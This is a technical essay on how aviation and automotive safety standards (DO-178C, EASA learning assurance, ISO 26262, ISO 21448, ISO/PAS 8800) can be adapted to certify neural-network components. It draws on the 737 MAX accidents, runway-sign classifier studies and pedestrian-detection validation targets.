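The distinction matters when people use aviation as a model for regulating AI. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and that statistical tests check whether the system meets it. They cite the 10⁻⁹ requirement for functions such as flight control as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Their proposal may have merit, but aviation is a poor precedent for it because the industry has never shown by testing that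 software meets 10⁻⁹.

Trained models may nevertheless get both a level, which would still determine the development work, and a number, which would limit how often the model may be wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects authorities to require both, although aviation engineers have so far allocated numerical objectives only to hardware. His example is a network that warns the crew of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The pilots also look for the signs, so the hazard assessment rates a missed warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, then allocates part of that limit to missed detections. EASA similarly asks, in its concept paper, for performance metrics that let engineers estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode.

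Railways use a scheme in which levels do correspond to numbers. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom, set out the safety integrity levels (SILs) and their tolerable hazard rates:

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, per function |
|---|---|
| 4 | At least 10⁻⁹ but below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | At least 10⁻⁸ but below 10⁻⁷ |
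| 2 | At least 10⁻⁷ but below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | At least 10⁻⁶ but below 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers decide how often a function may fail dangerously, and that rate determines its SIL. In an example from the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, is SIL 4, and door management is SIL 3. The rate applies to the function. For the software inside it, the SIL mainly determines which development methods the team should use, much as a DAL does.

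Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of these rates. The gap is probably real, but the two figures measure different things. A camera network that examines ten images a second and gets 99% of them right makes about 360 errors an hour. Few of those errors may be dangerous if the train overlooks an obstacle only when the network misses it in several images in a row. However, the average doesn't show whether the network misses one kind of obstacle every time, which would be dangerous.

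### What a higher level buys

For ordinary software, a higher level means more objectives, and more of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. Rapita Systems counts 62 objectives in DO-178C at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. The number requiring independence rises from 8 at level C to 21 at level B and 33 at level A. Moving from C to A therefore adds nine objectives but raises the number requiring independence by 25.

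The industry's record supports the approach as a whole. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. However, this record does not separate the effect of the levels from that of redundancy, pilots and the rest of the safety system, or show how much safer level A software is than level C.

The extra checks make sense if most dangerous mistakes are human errors that another person can find, such as an ambiguous requirement or a wrong line of code. The code around a trained model can contain such mistakes too, but the model's own errors come from how it generalises from its training data. As Pai notes, a frozen model always gives the same response to the same input. An independent team that reruns the supplier's test set may catch a scoring mistake, but it will get the same wrong answers from the model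 and learn nothing about other inputs.

More independence could help if the second team collected its own data. In the aircraft example, that team might test old batteries in winter, a case the first team had left out. Mapping "independent review of test results" to "a second engineer signs the test report" would keep the wording of the objective but lose most of its value.

EASA attributes its ceiling at the highest levels to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. So it does not assume that doing more of the level C work would be enough for level A. That seems like sound engineering to me, although researchers have little direct evidence of how much each activity reduces a trained model's errors.

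### How a wrong severity rating undermined the 737 MAX

The assigned level of rigour can be wrong before development starts. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

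The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard assessment in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem, counter it with the controls and follow a known procedure if it continued. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that the failure would set off, including a shaking control column and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. The accident crews had to deal with all of these together.

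Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that because of the major rating, Boeing did not have to do more rigorous failure analyses. The incorrect assumptions about pilots also made reliance on a single sensor appear acceptable. During development, Boeing had increased the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but according to the KNKT, MCAS never moved it the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator tests for the hazard assessment.

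Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which was written after the accidents, the severity rating determines how much analysis an applicant must do. An applicant can sometimes rely on a qualitative assessment for a major condition, but for a catastrophic one must provide a detailed analysis and show that no single failure can cause it. If Boeing had rated the condition as catastrophic, the single-sensor design would have been unacceptable however reliable the sensor was.

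More rigorous software development would probably not have helped. MCAS did what its specification required when the sensor reading was false, so extra checks against that specification would have confirmed the dangerous behaviour as correct. This is also why the clean record that Levy and Perl cite is consistent with two crashes in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Following that law, the FAA's guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilot response times. Applicants who rely on crew action should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and update the hazard assessment as the design develops.

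The same problem could arise with the battery gauge. The aircraft maker might first rate it as an advisory display, then let the network reduce motor power automatically when it estimates that little energy is left. A falsely low reading could then reduce power during take-off, when the pilot needs it most. The aircraft maker would have to repeat the hazard assessment before relying on the old level, even if the network and its test results had not changed.

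## Adapting aviation's software objectives to a trained model

A hazard assessment sets the design assurance level, and DO-178C lists the objectives for that level. Rapita Systems counts 26 objectives at level D and 62 at level C, the largest increase between levels. Most of the objectives that are hard to meet with a neural network first apply at level C.

At level D, the team writes high-level requirements stating what the software must do, traces them to the system's requirements, and tests the finished program against them. From level C upwards, the team must also write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, keep two-way links between requirements, code and tests, and then measure structural coverage.

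### What the coverage objectives measure

The structural coverage required increases with the level, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* sets out. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level B, tests must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the team must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

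Suppose a program opens a cargo door if the aircraft is on the ground and either the engines have stopped or someone has switched on an override. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | On the ground | Engines stopped | Override on | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
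| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the engines, and tests 3 and 4 for the override. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, MC/DC ideally needs only one more test than there are conditions. A decision with ten conditions would need 11 tests instead of 1,024. The method is informative because programmers build a program's behaviour out of decisions like this one.

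### Full coverage of a tiny network

Consider a neural network that should report how far apart two altimeter readings, a and b, are in thousands of feet. It has two hidden neurons, and this code runs it:

```
for i = 1 to 2:
    s = w[i,1] * a + w[i,2] * b
    if s > 0:
        h[i] = s
    else:
        h[i] = 0
y = v[1] * h[1] + v[2] * h[2]
```

Training has set the first neuron's parameters w to 1 and −1, the second neuron's to −1 and 1, and both output parameters v to 1. For readings of 5 and 3, the first neuron produces 2 and the second produces 0, so the output is 2, which is correct. That one test executes every statement. The decision "s > 0" is true for the first neuron and false for the second, and it contains only one condition, so the same test also achieves decision coverage and MC/DC.

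Suppose training had set the second output parameter to 0. The test would still give 2, and coverage would still be complete by the level A measure. But for readings of 3 and 5 the output would be 0, which would indicate that the altimeters agreed when they were 2,000 feet apart.

A programmer would probably have written "if a > b, return a − b; otherwise, return b − a". The same test would leave the second half of that program unexecuted, and the coverage results would show testers the missing case. The network runs the same lines in both cases, so its coverage results wouldn't show that one was untested. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of a network's code. An engineer could spot the stray zero among six parameters, but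 an image network can have millions of parameters.

### The objectives, family by family

DO-178C groups its 71 objectives into ten families. Five of these cover verification and contain 43 of the objectives. The table builds on Dmitriev and colleagues' analysis, which focused on level D, but gives the objective count at level A.

| Family | Objectives | Verdict for a frozen neural network |
|---|---|---|
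| Planning | 7 | Direct counterpart. The plans must explain how the team will handle missing traceability and coverage |
| Development | 7 | Direct counterpart for high-level requirements and code. Replacement evidence for low-level requirements, in the form of the trained model |
| Checking requirements | 7 | Direct counterpart for written requirements. Replacement evidence for datasets, through sampling and review |
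| Checking the design | 13 | Replacement evidence for accuracy, through tests of the trained model. No counterpart for tracing parameters to requirements |
| Checking the code | 9 | Direct counterpart for the code that runs the network |
| Testing the program | 5 | Direct counterpart for tests against high-level requirements, though the result is usually a success rate |
| Checking the tests | 9 | Direct counterpart for coverage of high-level requirements. No counterpart for structural coverage of learned behaviour |
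| Configuration management | 6 | Direct counterpart, with extra tools for large datasets |
| Quality assurance | 5 | Direct counterpart |
| Liaison with the authority | 3 | Direct counterpart |

What replaces low-level requirements depends on where in the development process the network is trained. Dmitriev and colleagues train it during system development, then hand it to the software team as a finished design. They borrow this arrangement from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. Because a network consists of simple arithmetic, a programmer can write code directly from it, as from any other low-level requirements, but a reviewer cannot check its parameters by reading them.

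The team could instead have treated the parameters as a data file that the program loads, like a configuration table. DO-178C would then have required the team, even at level D, to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues rule this option out because they consider such verification impossible for a large network. Calling the parameters "design" removes the problem at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. A reviewer should notice when a supplier has made that choice, because the network is equally hard to understand under either classification.

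### Learning assurance step by step

European guidance uses learning assurance to fill much of the gap. This is EASA's term for planned, systematic work showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs outside its training data, and be robust to small disturbances and abnormal conditions.

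Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped process, which adds a second V for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) worked out its later steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried much of the process on a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. A camera films the view ahead while the aircraft taxis, a network finds the airport signs, and ordinary text-recognition software reads them. In the simplest version, the system reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it, which justifies level D.

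**Requirements and operating domain.** This step yields reviewed requirements with measurable limits. The classifier had to work in normal light and clear visibility, recognise signs within 75 metres, and achieve an average precision above 95%. The team chose these numbers arbitrarily, which is reasonable for a demonstration but not for a product. It also defined precision as the share of real signs that the network finds. Machine learning engineers call that recall, and false alarms do not lower it. A supplier could therefore meet the 95% requirement with a system that reports signs that aren't there, although the team did test separately that the network ignored other objects with writing on them.

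**Data requirements.** The team next specifies which conditions the data must cover and how accurate the labels must be. In a later version of the project, the dataset requirements listed three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. One dataset came from the earlier study, which had kept 500 images, so it could not contain every combination. The required distances ran only from 10 to 16 metres, although the team had carried over the requirement to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. Tracing every image to a data requirement would not reveal this mismatch, because it is between the data requirements and the system requirements.

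**Collecting and checking data.** The evidence here is version-controlled datasets, records of label checks, and links from images to requirements. For the level D study, the team generated its 500 images with a flight simulator and hand-labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Some of the simulator's labels gave imprecise positions for the signs, and some conditions had too few images. The team found these faults while investigating poor test results, so the earlier reviews had evidently missed them.

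**Training.** A good training record lets someone else reproduce the model from the same data, settings and software. The sign team searched over four settings and reached an average precision above 99% on the validation set. A team that tries too many settings may find one that suits the validation set by luck.

**Verification of the trained model.** The team tests the model on data kept out of training and passes the failures it finds to the safety assessment. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. At first, the sign classifier did worse on its test set than on its validation set. The team repeatedly examined the failures, improved the data, and retrained and retested the network until it passed. The final model scored above 99% on simulated and real images combined.

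This procedure is good debugging practice, but it makes the score less credible because the test set helped shape the model. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control repeated evaluation on a test set or lose their guarantees about new data. A fresh set of images, used only once, at the end, would have given a more credible score.

**Implementation.** Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, which is usually less powerful than the computers used for training. They may store the parameters with fewer digits or remove some of them. They must document each change and show that it does not degrade the model, since rounding could lower the model's score for a faint sign below the detection threshold.

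**Verification of the deployed version.** The final tests measure speed and memory use on the real hardware and check that the conversion has preserved accuracy. Dmitriev and colleagues tested only on a desktop computer, arguing that conventional methods cover the rest. Those methods do cover generating and testing the code, but Cima and colleagues treat the conversion's effect on accuracy as a fundamental question, and a desktop test cannot measure that effect. One practical check is to run the same images through the original and converted models and compare the outputs, though this covers only the images chosen.

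Alongside these last steps, engineers independently check that the data still matches the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.

### Taking the sign classifier from level D to level C

The team considered 11 development and verification objectives in the level D study. It met most of them with written requirements, tests and peer review, and left three out of scope. It saw no need to divide a single network into an architecture, and it regarded loading the program and checking it on the aircraft's computer as conventional work. It did not have to solve the problems of traceability and structural coverage, because those objectives do not apply to the network at level D.

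*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a level C system that warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a sign it should not. This system adds a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. The networks had different designs, and different people built them in different programming languages with images from different flight simulators. The monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes around it overlap too little.

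The team measured overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The average was 0.66. The team set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from how far wrong a box could be before it caused a hazard. At that minimum, two boxes of equal size pass if they share about half their area. The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The fitted curve implies about 0.15.

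The new network scored 100% average precision on its own simulated test set. Of the 23 further objectives that the team analysed for level C, it reports meeting 14 directly, covering four through tests of the model instead of the final program, and justifying five by the two-network architecture. The detailed list attributes only four to the architecture:

- identifying low-level requirements that do not come from higher ones
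- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- covering the program's statements with tests

The remaining objective concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control one another. The team considered conventional methods adequate for this objective and left it out of the study.

A monitor that blocks some wrong outputs makes the system safer, but it does not replace coverage analysis, which can reveal a missing test or an unwanted function before the aircraft flies. The monitor acts only when the two networks disagree, and it does not show what either network would do with an untested image. Dmitriev and colleagues also found no EASA objective matching either of the two coverage objectives. "No counterpart, with protection from the architecture" would therefore be a fairer entry in a compliance table than "met".

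The design also relies on developing each network to level D while claiming level C for the system. EASA's concept paper does not allow this reduction inside a single machine learning constituent. An applicant might argue that the two networks are separate constituents, but would need EASA's agreement before relying on that argument.

The study provides little information about levels A and B. The team described a version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would need one of those levels, but did not build it. That version would have to meet stricter coverage objectives and pass more independent checks. It would also need evidence on how often both networks make the same mistake, but the team measured only how closely they agree. Both networks learned from simulated images, so a real sign that looks unlike either simulator's version could cause both to fail.

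### What regulators have accepted

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes a level D network that got further with a certification authority. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Collins developed the small network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle novel certification questions.

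This is better evidence of regulatory acceptance than the sign classifier, although the account comes partly from the applicant. The task also looks easier to assure, because the original algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for as many test cases as Collins wanted, whereas someone has to label each real photograph of a runway sign.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on guidance for levels A and B, which is why the industry's draft standard stops at level C. They also report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements, and provide evidence, on six characteristics:

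- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in input
- how completely the data covers valid inputs

The sign classifier partly supports the FAA's objection. The team recorded how it addressed each objective in its study, but a reader cannot tell from this how often the system would miss a real sign at 50 metres. A good test score is not enough either, because only the process record shows that the team used the test set repeatedly.

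Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that without a common approach, applicants may have to certify the same product twice, which could cost enough to stop some projects. They recommend joint FAA and EASA pilot projects and early acceptance of the industry standard once it is published. A separate FAA-sponsored final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It covers work from 2021 to 2024, so it does not assess the latest drafts.

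### Overarching Properties as an alternative

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) as the basis for another means of compliance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a final report for the FAA, applies them to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and the flight management system uses the estimates to steer. The report assumes level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

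For intent, the team must show that the requirements and training data capture what people want under foreseeable conditions. For correctness, it must show that the network meets those requirements, using data not used in development. Innocuity is harder to show because engineers cannot divide a network into wanted and unwanted parts. Paul and colleagues instead require the team to identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable event, and to write a requirement that deals with each one, either for the component or for equipment that receives its output. A wrong answer to a valid image counts as one of these failure conditions.

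A single network cannot detect such an answer, so the design uses three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must report a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would catch three different errors, but it would miss the same error in two networks because their outputs would still agree.

A shared error is plausible at night. The network that Paul and colleagues examined was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, and its error on night images was four to six times its error in other conditions. This figure adds squared errors in position to squared errors in heading, so it does not show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. The images also came from a camera on the right wing, while the proposed system has cameras on the nose and left wing too.

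Paul and colleagues call their work a foundation and do not claim that the network has the three properties. They leave open how to test whether a dataset represents a complex environment, how to filter out unusual inputs and how to estimate the network's probability of failure. They also concede that it is hard to prove that a team has identified every failure condition. The approach improves on a DO-178C compliance table because these gaps appear as unsupported statements in the argument. An applicant would still need evidence to fill them, and most of it would come from the same data checks and tests that learning assurance uses.

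### What the accident record can support

Supporters of DO-178C can cite Levy and Perl's report of no software-caused crashes. This evidence matters because the standard does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. An FAA report reconstructs the argument, some of which DO-178C only implies. Long experience without a software-caused crash is a good reason to think that the objectives, together with the rest of the aviation safety system, work for conventional software.

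That experience also supports the parts of the process that apply unchanged to a learned component, such as configuration management and checks on the surrounding code. It offers much less support once a team replaces traceability and structural coverage with something else, because it comes from aircraft whose software met those objectives, and nobody knows how much each one contributed to the safety record.

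The crash record is also a poor measure of software at levels C and D. By definition, a failure at those levels should not destroy an aircraft, so the software could fail fairly often without affecting the record. The record is therefore most informative about levels A and B, which EASA's concept paper and the draft industry standard both exclude for machine learning.

Records for learned components need to include wrong outputs as well as accidents. For example, Collins could log the altitudes its network recommends in service and later compare them with the original algorithm's outputs.

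## Adapting automotive safety analysis to models that fail without breaking

Carmakers deal with malfunctions under ISO 26262:2018 and with performance insufficiencies under ISO 21448:2022. Since December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 has extended both standards to AI.

### Which standard covers which error

A car may use a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images so that it can brake for them. If a damaged memory chip alters one of the network's parameters, the network malfunctions and ISO 26262 applies. ISO 26262 also covers a programming mistake that swaps the red and blue channels of every image. If the chip and the code are fine but the network still misses a man in a dark coat, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, called a performance insufficiency, as well as gaps in the specification, such as a requirement that omits people in wheelchairs.

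Most errors of a trained model come from how the network generalises. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used for its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, and explains why ISO 26262 handles such errors badly. The standard expects developers to resolve every error they find. But if a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, no current perception system will do this every time, and more testing will always find more violations.

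ISO 26262 also assumes that the specified behaviour is safe. If nobody specified how the car should treat potholes, the hazard analysis will not cover them. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, since MCAS did what its specification required.

A low ASIL does not show that a component is safe either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module rated QM under ISO 26262 can still miss an object and create a hazard. Under ISO 21448, a team may drop a hazardous behaviour, however rare, only if each hazard it could lead to is generally controllable or harmless.

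ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the car understanding its situation through sensors and processing. The battery gauge discussed earlier does not need that understanding. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) assessed a similar AI battery estimator using ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but not ISO 21448. The gauge's network can still generalise badly, just as the pedestrian detector can, so carmakers had no dedicated standard for that part of the risk until ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024.

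### The ISO 21448 loop for a pedestrian detector

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers redesign the system to deal with known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The clause numbers below follow the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The detector is hypothetical.

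| Clause | Activity | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design | Brake for people in the car's path, in towns, by day and night |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | Braking late can injure a pedestrian; braking for nothing can cause a rear-end collision |
| 7 | Find insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Dark clothing at night; a person hidden by a parked van |
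| 8 | Modify the design | Add night images; slow down beside parked vehicles |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Choose tests and pass marks for each hazard |
| 10 | Test known scenarios | Stage each triggering condition on a track |
| 11 | Look for unknown scenarios | Drive long distances; search in simulation |
| 12 | Decide on release | Argue that the residual risk is acceptable |
| 13 | Monitor in service | Check that misses are as rare as the team estimated |

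A triggering condition is something in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) gives the example of an automated car approaching as a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot predict what hidden people will do. This results from a specification insufficiency, because the specification did not state that hidden areas exist and may contain people. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area.

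The team can then require the training data to include labelled hidden areas, a requirement it could not have derived from the network's test score without analysing the street. More training data can't help a camera see through a van, so the car must also be able to slow down when it can't see enough. This analysis has a direct counterpart for trained models, as does aviation's hazard assessment.

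Unknown scenarios are harder to address. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the search for them by generating layouts with clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, then running them in a 3D simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as an unknown hazardous scenario. The team can then fix the problems this exposes, but the number of scenarios found does not show how many remain, and the search can only vary features that someone thought to put in the simulator.

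### Showing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Under ISO 21448, the team first sets an acceptance criterion, which is a level of risk, and then a validation target, which is a test result that would show the criterion is met. In the standard's worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The team works out the collision rate from national traffic statistics.

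For missed pedestrians, suppose the team accepts one dangerous miss per 10 million kilometres. If misses occur independently at a constant rate *A* per kilometre, the car must cover a distance of

−ln(α) ÷ *A*

without one, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is actually too dangerous. With α at 5%, the distance is about 30 million kilometres. A hundred test cars driving 100,000 kilometres a year each would need three years. A single miss would fail the test, and after a redesign the count would start again.

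An annex to ISO 21448 offers a shortcut, which splits the rate in two:

rate of misses = rate of encounters × probability of a miss in an encounter

Suppose the team shows that a pedestrian steps into the car's path at most once per 10,000 kilometres. The detector is then allowed to miss at most one encounter in a thousand. If the team splits the 5% equally between the two estimates, it needs about 3,700 encounters without a miss to show that the detector meets this limit. Waiting for these on the road would take about 37 million kilometres, which is longer than the original test. The shortcut therefore saves effort only if the team can stage the encounters or replay old recordings, and show that these resemble those the car will meet.

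The 3,700 encounters also support only a claim about average performance. If nearly all took place in daylight, the detector could fail regularly at night and still pass. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that the annex assumes a single environment and does not state what holds in another. They tested this on networks that detect cars in laser scans. Their system discards detections with high uncertainty, and the target limits the average share of false detections among the rest. They chose an uncertainty cutoff in one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain.

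For one measure of uncertainty, a cutoff chosen to keep the share of false detections under 10% in clear weather gave about 9% there and 17% in rain. A common score for how well the measure separates true detections from false ones was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, so a team watching only that score would have missed the change. When Patel and Jung set a stricter limit of 1%, the cutoffs that still met it in rain kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A pedestrian detector could likewise meet a false-alarm target by ignoring most pedestrians, so any such target needs a second one for misses.

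These results treat frames as independent, but frames from one drive are not, because they show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive in either direction. Their formula requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a cutoff for a 1% limit and 368 more to test it. The validation set of the public dataset they used had 24 daytime rain recordings. The frame counts are therefore good evidence that a target can fail to carry over, but they cannot show how often this happens.

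Conditions can also be too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a vision-language driving model under increasing sensor noise. A single noise limit for all driving was needlessly cautious in four of six scenarios. Two kinds of disturbance could also produce the same average steering path error even though one caused severe errors more often. A single "sensor noise" entry in the hazard list would hide both differences.

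### ISO 26262's software methods in 2017

Before ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 existed, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how much of ISO 26262 could apply to machine learning in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard, 34 of them for individual software units, and judged that about 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply to a machine learning component. Part 6 includes rules, such as initialising every variable, that suit code written by a programmer but are irrelevant to learned parameters.

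"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" (Salay et al., 2017) identifies problems in five areas: identifying hazards, describing faults and failure modes, using training sets in place of specifications, using machine learning for very large parts of a system, and the required techniques themselves. It gives pedestrian recognition as an example of a function nobody can fully specify. People recognise pedestrians easily but cannot write down a complete set of rules for doing so, and a training set gives only examples.

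The count is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. It was also based on judgements about whether each technique could apply, not on measurements of how much safety would be lost without it. A follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), adapted the requirements of Part 6 one by one for supervised learning and proposed new ones where there were gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 now has its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, in an informative annex, which sets no requirements.

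### What ISO/PAS 8800 added

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the life of an AI system from its safety requirements to its monitoring on the road. ISO lists the first edition as "to be revised", so a compliance claim should name the edition. The document works alongside the older standards. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still applies to ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs, even inside the AI system.

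**Data.** ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as ISO 26262 treats software, with requirements, a design, verification and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties the standard specifies: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset with no night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Putting one video frame in the training set and the next in the test set violates independence.

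The standard also recommends safety analysis of the dataset. In one method, the hazard and operability study, analysts take guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" and consider what each would mean for the data. For the pedestrian detector, "less" might mean too few people at night, and "wrong" might mean children labelled as adults.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm also show what a finished requirement could look like. One sample calls for at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. This is easy to check but proves little. In Patel and Jung's public dataset, a 20-second recording holds about 40 labelled frames, so 55 recordings would be enough. A better requirement would count independent drives for each triggering condition. Dataset requirements serve as evidence in place of a specification nobody can write, and how well they do so depends on choices such as what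 to count.

Developers can build claims on safety-related properties of the AI system, such as robustness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares several standards and rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive on machine learning risks, including poor robustness, poor generalisation and lack of explainability. The paper concludes that, even together, the standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

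ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument that the AI system is safe. The developer must revisit this argument while the cars are in use. The document does not set detailed requirements for process or product, because ISO considered AI uses too varied and the technology too fast-moving. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim of compliance without reading the argument.

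### Where the performance target comes from

An argument that a pedestrian detector is good enough needs a numerical threshold. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for the AI component. They argue that those standards do not explain how to do this for cars that let the driver look away from the road.

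The problem is manageable when the driver is attentive. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver can't control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so a simple limit on steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents it. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so the team can accept, for example, one such failure per 1,000 hours and check that figure in road tests. Once the driver looks away, nobody corrects the drift, so safety depends mostly on the perception system, and developers need a basis for setting its allowed error rate.

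ISO's introduction confirms the premise, since it excludes hazard and risk analysis from the document and leaves it to the vehicle-level standards. Nolte and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, read it the same way. They propose analysing the car's behaviour first and deriving the AI's requirements from that, as with the hidden pedestrian. This yields the right kinds of requirement but does not give an error rate, and they call it a starting point.

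Under ISO/PAS 8800, if an AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team can then restrict where the car drives or add another sensor. This feedback can help correct a bad target, but developers still need a way to set the initial one. Pai credits carmakers with published examples of model performance requirements that give reasons for the metric and the value, but these examples don't provide a method for choosing either.

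The best reply to the objection from Werling and colleagues is in ISO 21448 itself. Its annex calculates the acceptable rate of a hazardous behaviour by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by three probabilities: that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe. This works reasonably well for an emergency brake that rarely acts. However, Betschinske and colleagues relay a warning that a car which drives continuously influences the situations it gets into, so these probabilities depend on the system under test. The objection therefore holds for continuous driving, the case Werling and colleagues had in mind.

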